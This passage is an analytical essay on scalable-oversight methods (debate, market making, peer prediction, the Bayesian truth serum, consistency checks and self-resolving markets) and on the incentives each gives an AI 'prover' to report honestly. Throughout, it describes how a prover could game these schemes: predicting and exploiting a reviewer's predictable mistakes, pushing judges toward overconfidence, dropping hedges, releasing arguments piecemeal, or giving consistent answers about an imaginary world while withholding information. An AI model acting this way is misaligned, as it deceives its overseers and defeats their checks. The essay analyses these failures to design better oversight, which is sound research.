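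Real correlations are likely to be messier. Bowkis and colleagues point out that a group of papers can be correlated even if no two of them are. The correlations can also change suddenly. If a new system learned to manipulate its own training, every paper that had assumed it couldn't would become unreliable at once. A developer could simplify the analysis by relying on a few key papers, but would then have to trust whoever chose them.

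### What joint probabilities can fix

In prover-estimator debate, the estimator can express correlations because it assigns a probability to every combination of subclaims. In the ten-paper example, it could assign a 20% probability, before seeing any results, to all ten tests failing to detect an unsafe system. If the estimator ignored a correlation that the prover recognised, the prover might be able to exploit the mistake. Training should therefore teach the estimator about correlations that the prover can recognise.

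The debate is less likely to help with correlations that neither debater has noticed. The estimator only has to be accurate enough that the prover can't tell its probabilities from the truth, and two copies of the same model will probably overlook the same flaw. The final human check doesn't help much, because it covers one subclaim and can't show which errors occur together. The estimator can't handle more than a few papers at once, because it has to keep track of every combination of them.

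The only training experiment so far had discouraging results. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained small Llama models to play both prover and estimator in debates about long reading passages. The prover's subclaims often drifted away from the claims they were meant to support. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, and its calibration didn't reliably improve. The setup also let the estimator give a separate probability for each subclaim, so it didn't really test joint probabilities. Guan and Hou think the main problem is that the theoretical incentives don't translate into something models can learn. However, their largest model had only 8 billion parameters and their debates were shallow, so the result is weak evidence of how today's best models would do.

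### What stability can fix

A limit on ρ seems more promising, because the definition of stability already allows for any correlation between errors. If a majority argument has ρ = 4 and each paper has a 5% chance of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a 20% chance of being wrong, even with the worst possible correlation. This bound protects against overconfidence, but it is far too weak for most safety assessments. To guarantee an error rate below 1 in 10,000, the judge would need each paper to have less than a 1 in 40,000 chance of being wrong.

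Stability also doesn't address what went wrong with the ten papers. Each paper could be correct that the system passed its test, so an opponent that sampled the papers would find nothing false. The mistake is in the aggregator, which treats ten passed tests as proof of safety. Li and colleagues require an aggregator to give the right answer whenever the subclaims are right. They assume that people can easily verify this, but verifying it is the hard part when the evidence is correlated.

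The prover could add a subclaim that the ten tests don't share a flaw that would make them miss an unsafe system. This would at least tell the judge what to check. But the ten reassuring results raise the chance of a shared flaw from 20% to about 33%, since a flaw would make such results more likely. An honest prover therefore has only about 67% credence in the subclaim, but under Li and colleagues' rules it can only say "true" or "false". The argument then omits its doubt about a shared flaw, which accounts for nearly all of the remaining danger.

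Another way to get a stable argument is to collect enough independent evidence for each judgement. But Brown-Cohen and colleagues warn that asking people about each piece of evidence isn't enough to confirm that the pieces are independent. The judge has to know something about where the evidence came from. Brown-Cohen and Irving leave open whether a person who sees three pieces of evidence can tell if they are independent.

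I think Bowkis and colleagues' objection therefore stands, although "unable" is a little strong for prover-estimator debate. That protocol can represent a few correlated subclaims if the debaters understand how they are related. Nobody has shown that it can detect correlations the debaters missed.

### Subclaims that remain judgement calls

Even with the correlations worked out, some subclaims would still be hard to judge, such as the relevance of an experiment on a deliberately misbehaving model to a new system. Bowkis and colleagues warn that misjudging this relevance could invalidate every safety assessment that relies on the experiment. They also say it is unclear how often people judge subclaims better than the whole in this kind of research.

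A few wrong verdicts from a judge can cause many more mistakes in training. In *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) model debaters that have to learn the right answers from a judge's verdicts. They prove that, for some problems, the debaters can learn with only d mistakes if the judge is always right, but will make a number proportional to d × k if the judge is wrong k times. In ordinary online learning, where the learner sees the correct answers with k errors among them, its error rate can eventually fall to about the rate of errors in the feedback. In debate it may never get that low. These are worst-case results, and the effect may be smaller on real problems.

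*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) gives guarantees that depend on how often a check lets a false claim through and how often the person carries out the check incorrectly. Most formal work on debate instead treats people's judgements as correct by definition. For a crisp check, a developer can estimate both error rates by planting known errors and counting how many of them people catch. Planting a known error in a judgement about an experiment's relevance is much harder, because experts may not agree that it is an error.

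## Human verdicts as the standard for unsettled questions

When no event will ever settle a question, a developer can score the answers against a person's verdict instead. This could be the judge's opinion at the end of a debate, an opinion that experts share, or the conclusion people would reach if they thought about the question for a very long time. With a verdict as the outcome, a proper scoring rule works again, but it now rewards accurate predictions of what somebody will say.

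### Predicting the judge

Suppose a reviewer has to say whether a new AI system is free of covert aims. A prover has 30% credence that it is. The prover also knows that the reviewer trusts a test the system has passed and doesn't know the test's weaknesses, so it expects the reviewer to say yes with probability 80%. These are its expected Brier penalties:

| What the prover says | If the truth is the outcome | If the verdict is the outcome |
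|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.21 | 0.41 |
| 80% | 0.46 | 0.16 |

If the developer scores answers against the reviewer's verdict, the prover gets its best expected score by saying 80%, the reviewer's probability of saying yes. If it reports its own credence of 30% instead, its expected score is worse by 0.25, the square of the difference between the two probabilities. So the more predictably wrong the reviewer is, the more an honest prover loses.

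The problem won't be visible in the prover's record, because reviewers will accept about 80% of the claims it gives an 80% probability, making it look perfectly calibrated. ARC's human simulator, which reports what a person watching the screen would conclude, gets a perfect score in the same way.

Random mistakes do less damage. Suppose the reviewer is right 80% of the time on every question, whatever the truth is. A prover that gives a claim a 30% chance of being true expects a yes with probability 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 38%. A developer who knows how reliable the reviewer is can work back from 38% to 30%. This correction fails if the prover can tell which questions the reviewer gets wrong and the developer can't. An answer of 80% might then mean that the claim is probably true, or that it is the kind of false claim this reviewer believes.

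A prover that both argues and predicts the reviewer's verdict has a further incentive to mislead. If the reviewer will say yes with probability v, the prover's lowest possible expected penalty is v(1 − v), which is 0.16 when v is 80% and about 0.05 when v is 95%. The prover therefore gains by making the reviewer more certain, toward yes or no, whichever is easier. It may also learn to leave out hedges, because many AI judges give hedged arguments lower scores.

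### Verdicts after a debate

A debate could make the verdict a better standard by correcting the judge's mistakes before the judge decides. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) points out that training on such verdicts could teach AI systems to be honest, provided that the debate favours honesty.

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) tested whether debate helps people who already have strong opinions. They recruited 68 Americans, half with mainstream views about COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones, and used 121 claims that experts had checked against scientific papers. One claim was that homemade cloth masks block fewer airborne particles than surgical masks. Participants said whether a claim was true and how confident they were, went through three rounds of argument with AI systems, and then answered again. In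 debates, two copies of GPT-4o argued opposite sides. In the comparison condition, called consultancy, a single copy argued for a side chosen at random. Each condition had 448 sessions.

Debate raised the judges' accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%. After consultancy, accuracy fell slightly, from 61.4% to 60.0%. Judges with mainstream views were 15.2 percentage points more accurate after debate than after consultancy. For sceptical judges the difference was 4.7 points, which could easily be due to chance.

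The consultancy results show how far a single persuasive prover can move a verdict:

| Judge's first answer | Consultant's side | Sessions | Judges right at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 135 | 90% |
| Right | Wrong | 140 | 49% |
| Wrong | Right | 83 | 75% |
| Wrong | Wrong | 90 | 19% |

When a consultant argued for a false answer, it persuaded about half of the judges who had initially chosen the right answer to switch. Across all sessions, judges finally sided with the consultant 84% of the time when it was right and 63% of the time when it was wrong. A prover rewarded for predicting the verdict after arguing for a false claim should therefore give that claim a probability of about 63%.

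These figures measure how well judges resist a bad consultant, not how well they would do with a typical one. If judges reacted the same way to a consultant that was right more than about 70% of the time, they would be more accurate with it than they were after debate. But a developer who can't tell how often a prover is right still has a good reason to prefer debate.

The judges' stated confidence was a poor guide even after debate. Their average Brier penalty was 0.231, compared with 0.335 after consultancy. They would have received a penalty of 0.25 by claiming 50% confidence every time, and 0.21 by claiming 70%. So a developer who used their stated confidence as the standard would be training provers to match numbers that score worse than a constant 70%.

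An earlier experiment supports the same conclusion. In the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Julian Michael describes hiring half of New York University's debate team to argue about a story that the judges couldn't read. Judges were better calibrated and significantly more accurate after debate than after consultancy, though the experiment covered only this kind of question.

AI judges may give better verdicts than people. Rahman and colleagues had GPT-4o judge the debates while playing characters with the participants' backgrounds and beliefs. It was right 78.5% of the time when the debaters knew which character they were addressing, and 69.8% of the time without a character. But GPT-4o was also the debater, so judge and debaters may have shared mistakes that didn't show up on the experiment's COVID-19 claims.

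These results concern claims that are controversial among the public but have an answer in the scientific literature. The researchers needed those answers to find that about 30% of verdicts were wrong after debate. On a question without such an answer, the developer would use the same kind of verdicts as the standard and couldn't tell which ones were wrong.

### Working around systematic mistakes

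Irving's post *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* proposes a rule for handling systematic human errors, assuming they affect at most a small, unknown fraction ε of questions. When Alice defends a claim, her opponent Bob may choose up to a fraction ε of the questions and replace people's answers to them with whatever he likes. Alice can then win only with an argument that holds up no matter which answers Bob changes.

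For example, suppose there are 10,000 possible questions and ε is 1%, so Bob can rewrite 100 answers. If Alice's case for a lie detector depends on one person's judgement about whether the pilot study was well designed, Bob rewrites that answer and she loses, even if the person was right. If she has 500 experiments, people judge that 400 of them favour the detector, and a majority is enough, Bob can't stop her, because reversing 100 of those judgements still leaves 300. But the assumption fails if a shared blind spot makes people misjudge all 500 experiments, since those are 5% of the questions, more than the 1% allowed.

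Wei Dai, the reader who had asked how anyone could measure ε, also doubted that many claims would survive. In his analogy, Alice argues that a particular computer program will eventually stop, and she can use an oracle to find out whether any given program stops. Only a tiny fraction of the oracle's possible answers are relevant to her program, so Bob can rewrite them all. A specialised research question could have the same problem, because most of the questions that people can answer are unrelated to it.

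ε also depends on which questions it is measured on. People might misjudge only 1% of the questions they normally get, but trained debaters may steer every dispute towards strange questions that fall mostly within that 1%. The developer could instead measure ε on the questions that debates produce, which are easy to collect. That would require the much bolder assumption that people are rarely wrong about those questions.

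In practice, Bob can't list every answer he would reject, so Irving suggests saving a copy of Bob, called Cliff, before the debate begins. For each question, the developer asks Cliff whether to reject the answer, then resets him so that he can't adapt to what has happened. Sampling other questions shows whether he rejects too many answers. But Cliff has to have thought of every important mistake in advance, and Irving doesn't yet know how to let him work out his choices as the debate proceeds.

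Irving's reply to Dai suggested a fallback for choosing ε, in which a developer raises it until the system stops making progress on its task, then lowers it slightly. Irving calls this option "not amazing". The resulting value depends on how much caution the developer can add before progress stops, and may have little to do with how often people are wrong.

Another reader, Roger Dearnaley, called for a much richer theory of human error. Tired or rushed people make mostly random mistakes, while manipulated people make mistakes in a predictable direction. A prover that predicts verdicts benefits from predictable mistakes, so a developer most needs to know how common those are, which a single overall error rate doesn't show.

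### When experts disagree

Expert opinion seems a safer standard than one reviewer's verdict, but it requires the experts to agree. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether AI models can tell which proposals for AI safety research experienced researchers prefer. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals, three for each of 45 research problems. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in the field scored the proposals from 1 to 5, with four researchers assigned to each problem. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

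Before the discussions, two researchers agreed about which of two proposals was better only 53% of the time, which is close to chance. Discussion alone didn't help. Afterwards, agreement with researchers outside the pair was 49%, and it rose clearly above chance, to 68%, only when the researcher reported strong confidence. Baig and colleagues therefore built the test from pairs of proposals that one researcher had scored at least two points apart with strong confidence after discussion, and they treated that researcher's preference as the correct answer. Other researchers' scores matched it an estimated 77% of the time.

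The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched 60% of the 92 answers, and the others ranged down to about 41%. A model that guessed would usually score between 40% and 60% on this many pairs, so even the best result is barely distinguishable from guessing. The evidence is weaker still because the pairs reuse 50 proposals, some up to ten times. None of the other models did clearly better than guessing, although the newest came out most of a year after the oldest. General progress in AI therefore hadn't carried over to this test by August 2026.

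Some of the models' mistakes had little to do with research. Reversing the order of two proposals could change a model's stated probability by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much weight to how directly a proposal answered the original problem, although they were instructed not to. When Baig and colleagues showed the models examples of earlier preferences, the models often looked up which techniques particular researchers liked. Scoring against a verdict encourages models to look for such preferences, although these models did it badly.

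A prover asked to choose between two such proposals could be expressing confidence in any of these claims:

- A particular researcher will prefer proposal A.
- Most researchers would prefer A.
- A would produce more useful research.

Suppose that in every pair, the same share q of researchers prefers the more popular proposal. Two researchers chosen at random will agree with probability q² + (1 − q)². If they agree 53% of the time, q is about 62%. A prover with access to every researcher's opinion could be certain that most of them prefer proposal A, but should give only a 62% probability that a researcher chosen at random does. The funder can't learn from either figure how likely A is to produce more useful research. An honest prover has to state which claim its confidence is about. For example, "77% confident" would be a misleading answer about usefulness if the number came only from how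 often experts agree.

The reasons for disagreement are more helpful than the rate. Baig and colleagues used an AI model to sort the recorded discussions by cause. In 32% of cases, a researcher had misread the proposal or didn't know about earlier work, or both researchers found the text confusing. A prover should clear up such mistakes, but one rewarded for predicting the original scores would do better by anticipating the mistakes. Another 23% came from different expectations about facts, such as how well a technique would carry over to new models. A prover can give its own credence about those facts. In 21%, the researchers weighed importance, novelty and feasibility differently. The prover can then say which proposal is better on each weighting, as it would for different views about caged hens.

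The researchers also first had only 90 minutes to score 15 proposals, or six minutes each. In the online discussion of *TASTE*, a reader doubted that this was enough for "a considered opinion". More time might raise agreement by removing the misreadings, though it wouldn't make researchers value the same things. The published agreement rate also overstates how often experts agree, because Baig and colleagues deliberately removed the pairs on which researchers were unsure or nearly indifferent, and those may be the pairs on which a funder most wants advice.

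Developers could avoid opinion surveys by looking at what researchers go on to do. *IdeaTaste* (2026) tests how well AI models predict the problems and methods that a research community later pursues. Those choices are real events, so a scoring rule can use them. But a community can neglect a good idea, so *IdeaTaste* warns that a high score doesn't imply better research. A model in 1880 would have scored well by predicting that physicists would keep studying the aether.

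### The belief that no argument can shift

A verdict after long reflection should contain fewer misreadings and hasty judgements, but nobody can wait for one. Evan Hubinger (2020), in *AI safety via market making*, proposed training a model to predict it. The method uses two models, here called the predictor and the arguer. For a yes-or-no question, it works like this:

1. The predictor states the probability that the judge will give to "yes" at the end.
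2. The arguer writes whatever it expects will move the judge furthest from that prediction.
3. The predictor reads the argument and makes a new prediction. The two models repeat these steps until the predictions stop changing.
4. The judge reads all the arguments and states a final probability, which the developer uses to score the predictor.

Suppose the predictor starts at 80% for the claim that a lie detector works. The arguer brings up a failed test, and the prediction falls to 30%. The arguer then points out that the failed test used a faulty copy of the detector, and the prediction rises to 45%. If nothing else would change the judge's mind, the prediction stays at 45%. After enough training, the predictor should predict 45% immediately. The developer then keeps the predictor and discards the arguer.

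The name comes from an analogy with prediction markets, where people buy shares that pay $1 if an event happens. Suppose a share costs 40 cents and a trader with $10 can do something to raise the event's probability to 60%. The trader buys 25 shares and raises the probability, which makes the shares worth $15 on average, for an average profit of $5. If the trader could lower the probability instead, they could profit by betting against the event. A price that has stopped moving therefore suggests that nobody can still profit by changing the probability. In Hubinger's scheme, the event is the judge's final belief, and arguments are what can change it.

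Both models have to optimize only their reward for the current step, which Hubinger calls per-step myopia. An arguer that planned ahead could release its information piecemeal. If it had five good points on each side, it could alternate between them and collect a reward for each of ten swings, whereas a myopic arguer should immediately present everything that pushes in one direction. Hubinger thinks developers could check for per-step myopia more easily than they could check that a model isn't planning across whole debates.

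Whether the stable belief is true depends on the judge. Suppose a detector doesn't work, but a misleading chart makes it look impressive, and only a statistical explanation shows what is wrong with the chart. Two judges might respond as follows:

| What the judge has read | Belief of a judge who follows the statistics | Belief of a judge who doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50% | 50% |
| The chart | 85% | 85% |
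| The chart and the explanation | 10% | 80% |

If no other argument would move either judge, the predictor should settle on 10% for one and 80% for the other. The arguer has revealed everything in both cases, and the predictor may know that the detector doesn't work. The method tracks the truth if, for every false belief, the arguer can find a correction that the judge can follow and that no misleading argument can then undo. Otherwise it tracks what the judge finds persuasive. Hubinger acknowledges that the process may settle on a falsehood if people find false arguments more convincing than true ones. He hopes that letting the arguer question earlier copies of itself will expose lies, but the chart in this example could be accurate in every detail, so there may be no lie to expose.

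*From Competition to Coordination* (2025) applies market making to groups of language models and describes the method as "an equilibrium of incentives rather than a contest of persuasion". That contrast is misleading, because market making rewards the arguer for changing the judge's mind.

Hubinger expects market making to come closer than debate to what people would believe on reflection, because it covers every argument that could move the judge, while a debate covers only the best cases for two positions. A reader of *AI safety via market making* replied that the judge has an easier task in debate, having only to decide which of two arguments is better. Suppose the judge can add two numbers at a time and the question is the sum of a million numbers. In a debate, halving the list about 20 times narrows the disagreement to one addition the judge can check. In market making, the judge has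 no reason to trust the arguer's total for half the list and would need roughly a million steps. The arguer could quote the predictor's own totals for the two halves, but the judge would then be relying on answers that nobody had checked.

### Verdicts on questions of value

Predicting people's considered verdict makes the most sense for questions of value. If the right answer to such a question is what people would endorse on reflection, a prover that accurately predicts their verdict has answered the question.

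But market making may not find such a verdict. A judge who sees film of caged hens may favour a ban, then oppose it after reading about a family that can barely afford eggs, and favour it again after another film. If the arguer can always find something that changes the judge's mind, the predictions never settle. Even if they do settle, the result might depend on which argument came first. The arguer also chooses whatever moves the judge most, while a person who wanted to reflect carefully might avoid the most upsetting films.

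Debate experiments like those on COVID-19 can't measure accuracy on the hen question, because it has no answer key. Researchers could instead have AI models argue both sides of the ban before human judges and measure how much the verdicts depend on things that shouldn't matter. They could reverse the order of the arguments, or give one side a more persuasive model and then swap the models. They could also show the judges the strongest points the debaters left out, ask them again a month after the debate, and score a prover on how well it predicted their later answer.

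If verdicts often changed under these tests, a developer shouldn't train provers to match them. Stable verdicts would be more useful, but they could still be wrong. People who all grew up with the same attitude to farm animals might give the same answer in every version of the experiment, and training a prover to predict their answers wouldn't reward it for mentioning an objection that none of them took seriously.

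## Scoring answers against other answers

A developer who has neither an outcome to check against nor a trustworthy verdict can still score a prover's answers by comparing them with other answers. These can be other provers' answers, the prover's own answers to related questions, or later forecasts.

### Peer prediction

Suppose many provers have each privately seen the result of one test of a lie detector. They all know that 80% of such detectors work, that a working detector passes 90% of tests and that a faulty one passes 40%. The developer can't see the results and wants the provers to report them honestly.

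Rewarding provers for matching each other's reports would not make them report honestly. A prover that saw a failed test should still think there is a 60% chance that another prover saw a pass, so it would maximize its expected reward by reporting a pass.

Nolan Miller, Paul Resnick and Richard Zeckhauser proposed a better rule, called peer prediction, in *Eliciting Informative Feedback* (2005). It treats each report as a forecast of somebody else's report:

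1. The prover reports "pass" or "fail".
2. The developer works out what an honest prover with that result would expect. After a pass, there is an 85% chance that another prover also saw a pass. After a failure, the chance is 60%.
3. The developer picks a second prover and applies a proper scoring rule, such as the Brier penalty, to that forecast, using the second prover's report as the outcome.

If the other provers are honest, a prover that saw a failure has an expected penalty of 0.24 if it reports the failure and 0.30 if it reports a pass. A prover that saw a pass has an expected penalty of 0.13 if it reports the pass and 0.19 if it reports a failure. Honesty is therefore an equilibrium, meaning no prover can gain by changing only its own behaviour.

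Honesty isn't the only equilibrium, however. If every prover says "pass" whatever it saw, each gets a penalty of only 0.02, compared with an average of 0.15 when all are honest. Economists call this an uninformative equilibrium. According to Srinivasan, Karger and Chen's *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (2023), the most common remedy is to score provers on many similar questions and use the statistical pattern of their answers to give honesty a better score. The original method also requires the developer to know the 80%, 90% and 40% figures in advance, which is unrealistic for a new research question.

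### The Bayesian truth serum

Prelec (2004), in *A Bayesian truth serum for subjective data*, removed that requirement by asking respondents both to answer and to predict what share of respondents will give each answer. An answer's score is the logarithm of the ratio of its actual share to the geometric average of its predicted shares.

For example, if 60% of respondents say yes and everyone predicted 40%, each yes answer scores ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41, and each no answer scores about −0.41. A second score rewards accurate predictions, and here it is about −0.08 for everyone.

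Honest answers score higher because a respondent's own view is evidence about what others think. In the detector example, provers that saw a failure expect 40% of the others to report one, while provers that saw a pass expect only 15%. A prover that saw a failure should therefore expect failures to be more common than the group predicts. In a very large honest group, it scores 0.28 on average if it reports the failure and −0.29 if it reports a pass, even though it expects most others to report a pass.

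Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026), in *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*, set out the conditions under which this works:

- Respondents start with the same beliefs about how answers are likely to be distributed.
- Each has private information, which is independent of the others' once that distribution is fixed.
- Respondents with different information have different expectations about the others.
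- They try to maximise their scores, and the group is very large.

Some bad equilibria remain. If everyone gives the same answer and predicts that everyone will, all scores are zero, so nobody is punished for hiding what they know. On a yes-or-no question, a group that always states the opposite of its beliefs scores exactly as well as an honest group, because swapping "yes" and "no" doesn't change the scores. Mytsyk and colleagues expect training to avoid this second equilibrium because models start out mostly honest, and any mixture of honest and inverted answers scores lower.

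### Tests on language models

Mytsyk and colleagues used the truth serum to train models not to please users. They gave SmolLM3-3B, a small model, true-or-false questions accompanied by a user's opinion, and sampled 64 responses to each. Every response included an answer and a prediction of how people would answer, and the other responses determined its reward. On 100 test questions, adding the user's opinion changed 23% of the model's answers before training and 4% afterwards. Accuracy with the opinion present rose from 80% to 93%.

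The method needed no correct answers, but training on synthetic examples with correct answers reduced the changes to 1% with about an eightieth of the compute. Three of four other models barely improved on the same questions. The reason for the improvement is also unclear. Rewarding only the predictions worked almost as well, although that part of the score doesn't depend on the answer. Rewarding only the answers made the model give the same answer every time.

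Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, applied peer prediction to long written answers. A third model, called the expert, estimates how likely prover B was to give its answer, before and after reading prover A's answer. The expert doesn't have to decide which prover is right. If A's answer raises the probability from 40% to 60%, A scores ln 1.5.

Qiu and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 50,000 deceptive answers, which made it less accurate. Training it on peer prediction scores then recovered most of the loss, although the expert had only 135 million parameters, and worked better than training on the verdicts of a 7-billion-parameter judge. A weak expert may be an advantage because it can't work out the answer alone and has to rely on A's answer. Honest answers from A then improve the expert's prediction a lot, while deceptive ones do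 more damage to the prediction and to A's own score.

The method's results depend on who else is answering. With four provers and a 7-billion-parameter expert, a lone deceiver scored worse than the honest provers, but when two of the four were deceivers, they scored better. The method resisted deception better with a smaller expert. The correlation between a model's score and its accuracy also varied greatly by subject, from 0.80 across areas of mathematics to 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. Developers need the method least in mathematics, where they can usually check the answers.

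In Feng, Zhang and colleagues' *Peer-Predictive Self-Training for Language Model Reasoning* (2026), three small models answered mathematics questions in turn, and the last model saw the earlier answers. Each model then learned more from its own response when that response did little to predict the final answer. This training, done without an answer key, raised average accuracy by 2.2 to 4.3 percentage points on three benchmarks.

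### When provers share their errors

Peer prediction rewards information that helps predict other answers, and a shared mistake helps just as well as a shared fact. Copies of one model easily satisfy the condition that respondents start with the same beliefs, but those beliefs include the same misconceptions. Mytsyk and colleagues acknowledge that their reward would preserve a model's false beliefs.

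Different models share errors too. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared hundreds of models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on one leaderboard, where chance would give 33%, and 42% of the time on another, where chance would give 13%. Models from the same company agreed more often. More accurate models also shared more errors, even when they came from different companies, so choosing provers from different developers may help less as models improve.

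*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports a figure of 87% for questions on Colombian law. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one of 15 models answered correctly, but their majority vote was right only 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model.

Suppose two models are each right 80% of the time on questions with three wrong options. If their errors are independent, they will both be wrong on 4% of questions and choose the same wrong option on about 1%, so when they agree, they are wrong about 2% of the time. If their errors are instead correlated, so that they are both wrong on 12% of questions and choose the same wrong option in 60% of those cases, they are wrong 9% of the time when they agree.

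The problem extends to forecasts. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with about 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. By a formula in *Odds Law* (2026), three forecasters with that correlation are equivalent to about 1.2 independent ones. Asking the same model repeatedly doesn't solve this either. In *Consensus is Not Verification*, Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) found no consistent gain in accuracy on five benchmarks from polling methods that used 25 times as much computation as a single answer.

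Comparison works better when the models' errors differ. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) used agreement across models to choose among 12 answers from one strong model. On one benchmark, the chosen answer was right 57% of the time, while the strong model's most common answer was right 37% of the time. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (Gorbett and Jana, 2026) measured how improbable one model's answer was under a second model. Given one right and one wrong answer to general multiple-choice questions, this measure identified the wrong one 73% of the time, compared with 59% for the first model's own uncertainty.

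The truth serum can sometimes reward a prover for contradicting a shared mistake. Suppose 10% of provers have noticed that a lie detector's test is flawed and say that it doesn't work. They predict that 10% of provers will say so, while the other 90% predict 5%. The correct answer is then more common than predicted and earns 0.62. But if the majority had predicted 20%, perhaps because they knew that some provers distrust the test, the same answer would lose 0.62. If no prover has noticed the flaw, they all confidently agree and earn zero. So the score depends on how common an answer is compared with what provers predicted, whether or not the answer is correct.

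### Consistency checks and sure losses

A developer can also compare a prover's answers with each other, without knowing whether the claims are true. Suppose a prover gives a claim a probability of 0.7 and its denial 0.5. It should be willing to pay 0.70 for a ticket worth 1 if the claim is true, and 0.50 for a ticket worth 1 if it is false. A bettor can sell it both tickets for 1.20 and pay out exactly 1, so the prover loses 0.20 whether or not the claim is true.

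*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) measured inconsistency by the largest profit a bettor could guarantee by betting against a model's forecasts. It applied ten checks to models of the time, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. OpenAI's o1-mini failed the check on a claim and its denial more than half the time. A failure meant that the two probabilities were at least as inconsistent as 50% and 60%.

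They then compared each model's inconsistency with its Brier penalty on questions that had since been settled. Some came from prediction markets and others from news articles. A positive correlation means that less consistent models forecast worse:

| Check | Market questions | News questions |
|---|---|---|
| A claim and its denial add up to 1 | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| A reworded question gets the same probability | 0.57 | 0.13 |
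| The chance of A, times the chance of B if A happens, equals the chance of both | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| The current probability equals the average of what it would be after new evidence | 0.20 | −0.11 |
| All ten checks together | 0.62 | 0.49 |

The check on conditional probabilities was the best guide to accuracy. The check on new evidence, which a judge could use to question a prover that gives a probability of 50%, was a poor guide. Part of the correlation probably arises because better models are both more consistent and more accurate. But consistency predicted accuracy somewhat better than the models' error rates on a general knowledge test, which had correlations of 0.55 and 0.38 with the Brier penalty.

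Paleka and colleagues adjusted GPT-4o mini's forecasts to remove the profit a bettor could make from their inconsistencies. The forecasts became more consistent on the checks used for the adjustment, but not reliably on other checks, and they didn't become reliably more accurate. A consistency score that works for comparing models may therefore stop working once a developer trains on it.

A prover with no relevant knowledge can pass some checks by answering 50% to every question. Its answers for a claim and its denial add up to 1, and rewording a question doesn't change the answer. The conditional check catches this prover, because the probability that two claims are both true should be 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, and the prover answers 0.5. But no set of such checks will catch a prover that gives consistent answers about an imaginary world. The overconfident prover can give the lie-detection project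 a 90% chance of success and a 10% chance of failure, and adjust all its related answers to fit. The base-rate prover can do the same with a 10% chance of success and a 90% chance of failure, while still withholding the information it has about the pilot.

The checks do make it harder for a prover to be dishonest by simply giving the answers it predicts its judge will accept. People's beliefs are often inconsistent, so those answers may contradict each other. To pass, the prover would have to invent a consistent version of the judge's beliefs, which a capable prover could probably do.

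### Markets that close on a forecast

A self-resolving market uses the last forecast in place of an event. In the design by Srinivasan and colleagues:

1. Forecasters arrive one at a time. Each sees all earlier forecasts, has some private information and states a probability.
2. After each forecast, the market closes with a fixed probability, such as 5%, so nobody knows in advance who will be last.
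3. The last few forecasters receive a flat fee. Everyone else earns the amount by which their forecast improved on the previous one, according to the logarithmic rule, with the final forecast as the standard.

Suppose the forecast for the lie-detection project stands at 50%, a prover lowers it to 25%, and the market closes at 30%. The prover earns 0.08. If it had raised the forecast to 60% instead, it would have lost 0.10. If every forecaster repeats the opening 50%, nobody earns anything.

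The method needs a gap between the prover's report and the final forecast. If the prover were scored against the next forecaster's forecast, it could gain by misleading that forecaster. If that forecaster couldn't see the prover's report, the prover would have a reason to move its answer towards what everyone already believed. When enough independent information arrives during the gap, the final forecast is close enough to the truth that the prover gains from neither strategy. Srinivasan and colleagues prove that honesty is then an equilibrium.

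The proof requires forecasters who start with the same beliefs, reason perfectly and know that the others do too. Their private information must also be independent once the truth is fixed. AI provers with the same training are unlikely to meet this last condition. Suppose each forecaster reads one more reassuring paper about an AI system, and all of them overlook a flaw that the papers might share. They will lower their estimates of the chance that the system has covert aims towards zero, and they will score well for doing so when judged against the final forecast. A developer could give the provers different evidence, but they might still misread it in the same way.

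There is little practical evidence for such markets. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) describes a market on whether scientific studies would replicate, which predicted 75% of the results correctly. The organisers paid traders according to final prices because the replications were taking too long. But the traders had expected the replication results to settle their bets, so the market's success doesn't show that people forecast well when they know only another forecast will settle them.

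### Vague words and values

Agreement can be part of what makes an answer right when the question uses a vague word. Whether a glass is "pretty full" depends on how people use the phrase, so peer prediction could reveal something useful by rewarding provers for reporting how they would use it. But AI models may share conventions that people don't. In *Agreement Is Not Validity* (2026), three models classified students' difficulties in 100 mathematics tutoring conversations. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the models scored 0.76 to 0.78 with each other but only 0.52 to 0.60 with the consensus of human annotators. The humans could be wrong about the students too, but a funder who asks whether research is "promising" presumably wants to know whether it fits the funder's idea of promising, not one that AI models share.

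Consistency checks on vague questions need care because, on Field's account of vagueness, someone can honestly have a degree of belief of 0.1 that Sam is rich and 0.1 that he isn't. A bettor could buy a ticket on each claim from this person for 0.20 in total and collect 1, but only if somebody eventually rules that Sam is or isn't rich. If he stays borderline, neither ticket pays and the bettor loses the 0.20. A safer check is whether a prover applies its own standard consistently. If it calls a project with a 25% chance of success promising, it shouldn't deny that an otherwise identical project with a 30% chance is promising.

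A self-resolving market on "promising" would mostly reward provers for guessing how later forecasters will use the word. The funder would learn more from a market on a defined outcome, with a threshold set separately.

The truth serum has an advantage on questions about values because Prelec designed it for opinions. It could reward provers for honestly reporting whether they support a ban on caged hens, even if they expect to be in the minority. The result would be an honest survey of the provers' opinions, but it wouldn't show whether the ban is right. If all the provers learned from similar text, their agreement might only reflect the views about farm animals in that text.

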